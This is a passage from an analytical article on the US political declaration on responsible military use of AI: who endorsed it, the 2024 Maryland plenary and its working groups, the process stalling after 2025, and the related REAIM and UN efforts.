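DailyAI suggested, without evidence, that Israel and Ukraine had not joined because both were using AI in wars at the time. This explanation doesn't fit either country well. Ukraine had endorsed the declaration by March 2024, while still at war and experimenting with AI-guided attack drones. Israel had declined to endorse the much less demanding call to action in February 2023, as Ynetnews reported, eight months before the war in Gaza began. Israel may have been more generally reluctant to accept international commitments on military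 AI, but this too is a guess.

Norway was a more surprising absentee, because it belongs to NATO and had voted for the Austrian resolution. Depp noted in March 2024 that Norway had still not joined and called it a priority for American diplomats, but he gave no explanation. He worried that allies with different views on military AI might refuse to let their forces work with systems they considered unsafe.

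The campaign for a treaty may help explain the lack of Latin American states. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons and may have been wary of a voluntary American alternative. But Austria and Spain had also proposed negotiations, and both endorsed the declaration.

### Whether a pledge among the willing matters

Depp welcomed the new endorsements but doubted that they would change much by themselves. If the United States talked only to governments that already agreed with it, he argued, it was "simply writing down an existing norm". To influence behaviour, it needed to win over undecided states in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. He singled out the Philippines, where the United States might want to base autonomous systems.

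Marijan was concerned about adversaries. She had learned from years of talks on autonomous weapons that "allies talking to allies" did not solve the problem of hostile states. Voluntary agreements are easiest to make with friends, but in a crisis between rivals, each side needs to know what is permissible and how to reach the other. She expected states to eventually see the benefit of some binding rules.

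Kahn was more optimistic. She told Wired that the declaration was "incredibly significant" and might lead to binding agreements. In her later article, she called it a confidence-building measure, an arrangement in which states share information or follow agreed practices so that others are less likely to misread their actions. Her Cold War examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the requirement in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act to give notice of large troop movements. She argued that such measures worked because each dealt with a different part of the same danger.

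The comparison has a weakness, because those agreements were between adversaries. The hotline would have been little use if it had connected only NATO members. Without China and Russia, the declaration could do little to clarify the intentions of the countries most likely to misread one another.

But Kahn also argued that the declaration could make military AI less likely to malfunction, and this benefit does not depend on who else joins. If an endorsing state uses AI to monitor its airspace, better testing and better-trained operators would reduce the risk that it attacks a neighbour's civilian aircraft after the software mistakes it for a missile, whether or not the neighbour has endorsed the declaration. The benefit does depend on how many endorsing states would test or train differently because of the declaration. Probably few NATO members would, since the alliance's 2021 principles already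 covered much of the same ground.

The declaration could have more influence on governments that had no policy on military AI. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense hoped that less wealthy countries could use the exchanges to "get ahead of the issue" before they invested in the technology. Malawi or Liberia might therefore change its plans more than Germany would, but the immediate effect on military AI worldwide would be small.

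Any such influence also depended on continued American interest. The Trump administration later opposed a UN resolution on military AI because it feared "a global governance regime". Just Security contrasted this position with earlier American leadership on the subject.

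## What the endorsing states did next

The State Department had described the New York event as the start of implementation. The November text, as published by the department, ends with six commitments that set out what implementation involves. Endorsing states "will" apply the ten measures to their own military AI, make their support public and release appropriate information about what they are doing. They will also support other suitable efforts, keep meeting, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to other countries.

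The Declaration sets no format or deadline for reports and names no body to receive them. Nobody has the authority to check what a government says it has done, and a government that does nothing faces no penalty.

Other non-binding pledges have produced more public evidence of follow-up. In *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, an April 2024 interview in Arms Control Today, Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for the declaration, described one against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Some 155 countries had supported a UN resolution against such tests, and 37 had also made a national statement or passed legislation. These tests are easy to detect because they leave debris in space. Outsiders can't see whether a defence ministry has tested its targeting software properly, so they depend much more on what governments choose to report.

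### The meeting in Maryland

The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024, behind closed doors at the University of Maryland in College Park. The law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 of the 54 endorsing states attended, along with 14 non-endorsing states as observers.

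A State Department official had told Breaking Defense that organising the meeting was useful in itself, because each government had to work out whom to send and which of its agencies to involve. The benefit was modest but probably real for countries without a policy on military AI.

The delegates set up three working groups to continue the work until the next plenary.

| Working group | Led by | Measures |
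|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, transparent and auditable documentation, appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, unintended bias |

The groups covered nine of the ten measures. The exception was the first, the general promise to adopt and implement the declaration's principles.

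The United States took on the most technical measures because, as the Pentagon's Madeline Mortelmans said, this was "where we felt we had particular comparative advantage". American practice also dominated the plenary's agenda. Matthew Kuan Johnson took delegates through the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials of which he was the chief architect, and later reported that allies had responded enthusiastically. He also said that governments still lacked the processes, tests and metrics they would need to show that they were following the principles.

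Austria was leading the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons at the same time. In April 2024 it hosted a conference on these weapons in Vienna. More than 1,000 representatives from 144 countries attended, according to Palayer and Bruun's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Its willingness to lead a working group supports the American claim that the two efforts were compatible. Stewart told Arms Control Today that the United States could "eventually" accept a binding agreement if states reached a consensus on the best way forward.

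In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean illustrated what implementation might involve by warning against countries buying an AI application and then using it for something its developers had not designed it to do. Stewart raised the same danger in her interview. A defence ministry could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by recording the intended use of each system it buys and requiring new tests before changing that use. Neither official named a government that had adopted such a rule.

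Stewart's interviewers also asked about Lavender, an AI system that Israel had reportedly used to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review, and whether this was the automation bias that the declaration was supposed to prevent. She agreed that countries should take steps against automation bias but said she could not discuss the reports about Lavender. Israel had not endorsed the declaration, so she could not have accused it of breaking a promise, but she also chose not to use the declaration's measures as a public standard for judging the reported conduct.

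### New members, few visible results

Eight states joined between the launch and the plenary, including Ukraine, New Zealand and Bahrain. Mortelmans singled out Ukraine as a partner with unusual experience of using AI in a war. Dean said the endorsing states now came from every UN regional group, which means at least one Latin American or Caribbean country had joined since November.

New endorsements slowed after the plenary. Palayer and Bruun give a total of 58 endorsing states at the end of December 2024, the latest figure available. Only about four states had joined in those nine months, so most of the 14 observers had not endorsed the declaration.

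The United States had wanted the plenary to become an annual event, with other endorsing states as hosts. Between plenaries, smaller groups would hold workshops and wargames and report back. The second plenary was due in 2025, at a place still to be chosen.

The working groups were supposed to promote technical exchanges, share good practice and develop technical standards. In October 2024 a side event at the UN advertised the declaration as "delivering concrete solutions", but the description on UN Web TV mentions no finished product. Neither Palayer and Bruun nor Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* names any standard or report completed by a working group, or any government that changed its policy because of the declaration.

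The groups may still have achieved something. Stewart saw private discussion between governments as the advantage of the process, since UN meetings include every country and REAIM summits include activists and companies. Officials may speak more openly about their problems in private, and some may have taken useful advice home. Any influence would be hard to trace, because a government that wrote an AI policy in 2024 might have borrowed from NATO or REAIM instead. But the endorsing states had promised to release information about implementation, and it is hard to find any that would let an outsider judge the results.

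### American policy since 2025

The second plenary appears never to have taken place. Just Security reported shortly before the third REAIM summit in February 2026 that the process "stopped" when the US administration changed in 2025. No other source says this so directly, but several are consistent with it. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn, also from February 2026, describes capacity-building under the declaration as "previously done". Horowitz was well placed to know, having dealt with the subject at the Pentagon.

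In the next SIPRI yearbook, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) covers military AI diplomacy in 2025 but records no plenary or working-group meeting of the endorsing states. It mentions the declaration only because the UN secretary-general had listed it among existing initiatives.

In July 2025 the State Department merged the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, which had run the process and employed Stewart and Dean, with the nonproliferation bureau. A separate new bureau took responsibility for AI-related threats to national security. DiNanno (2026) told a Senate committee in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that this bureau promoted American AI security as "the international gold standard" and acted against adversaries who misused AI. He did not mention the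 declaration when describing either new bureau's work.

The administration stated its position on military AI diplomacy most clearly in November 2025, when the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in the UN's First Committee. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also opposed. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier, but now objected to any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN, calling it "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

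This objection did not rule out the declaration, which had never been a UN process. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States welcomed engagement with other countries on military AI "outside the UN". It also praised the Pentagon's early policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles, the main sources of the declaration's measures. The statement did not mention the declaration, though it would have been an obvious example of the cooperation the administration said it wanted. In June 2026 a senior State Department official still saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some AI issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

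By January 2026, Pentagon policy had moved further from the declaration. Just Security reports that the department's AI strategy of that month mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and allows "any lawful use" of the technology. The declaration also requires lawful use, but many of its measures, such as those on bias, documentation and automation bias, were meant to encourage good practice beyond what the law clearly requires. A policy that sets only legal limits gives officials little reason to promote such measures abroad, even if the armed forces continue to test their systems and train their operators.

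There is no public sign that the United States has withdrawn its endorsement, but the Trump administration has not reaffirmed it in any available official statement. The endorsement appears to stand formally, while the diplomatic process appears dormant.

None of the other endorsing states seems to have continued the process without the United States, even though their commitments did not depend on American participation, four of them had led working groups, and other countries were meant to host the later plenaries. This suggests that the process relied heavily on American staff and political backing.

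### REAIM after the American retreat

Many of the same governments kept working on military AI through REAIM. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. There, 63 countries, including the United States, adopted the Blueprint for Action. China did not adopt it, mainly because of the nuclear clause, according to Just Security.

Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 states present had endorsed the outcome document, "Pathways to Action", by the end. The total later rose to 45, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, and both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. The United States does not appear to have given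 a public reason for refusing.

The contents were similar to the declaration's and included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, rigorous testing, and operator training. States also agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which leaves them about as much discretion as the declaration's promise of "appropriate information".

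Of the 45 states that had endorsed the declaration alongside the United States by its launch, 34 also appear on the Spanish list, so most of the original group remained willing to support voluntary principles without American leadership. Norway and the Philippines, which Depp had wanted American diplomats to win over, are on the list too. The 11 original endorsers that did not join include Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. As a general explanation for the lower turnout, Horowitz and Kahn suggest that countries unsure of their future relations with Washington may hesitate to sign principles that a great power could oppose.

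Horowitz and Kahn proposed that REAIM take over some of the declaration's capacity-building. This would need an organisation that works between summits, which the states at A Coruña did not create. An expert commission set up after the first REAIM summit had recommended a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the outcome document included neither, and attributes this to the cost of sustaining new bodies. The summit ended with no indication of whether there would be a fourth.

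### The UN and Geneva in 2026

The UN now offers a forum with far wider membership. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted the military AI resolution by 167 votes to 5 and scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. Bruun and colleagues report that some states had told the secretary-general that initiatives outside the UN were useful but could fragment the discussion and weaken more inclusive efforts. The declaration was one of these initiatives. But the Geneva meeting was only for exchanging views, while the declaration's working groups were supposed to help governments apply measures they had already accepted.

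In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies, academics and civil society. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) called it the first international forum for key players on the issue, which overlooks REAIM. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, but he said the centre behind it had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. If so, the centre has some support from Russia and China, which stayed out of the declaration, and the Trump administration is willing to help fund UN research on military AI while opposing UN control of the technology.

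In November 2026, states at the separate talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, AFP reported. The United States was reluctant to make such an agreement binding. In the CCW expert group in 2025, it had argued that human control and judgment are useful guidance for complying with the law but not existing legal requirements, according to Bruun and colleagues. The declaration reflected a similar preference for voluntary good practice, but the United States had let the process behind it lapse.
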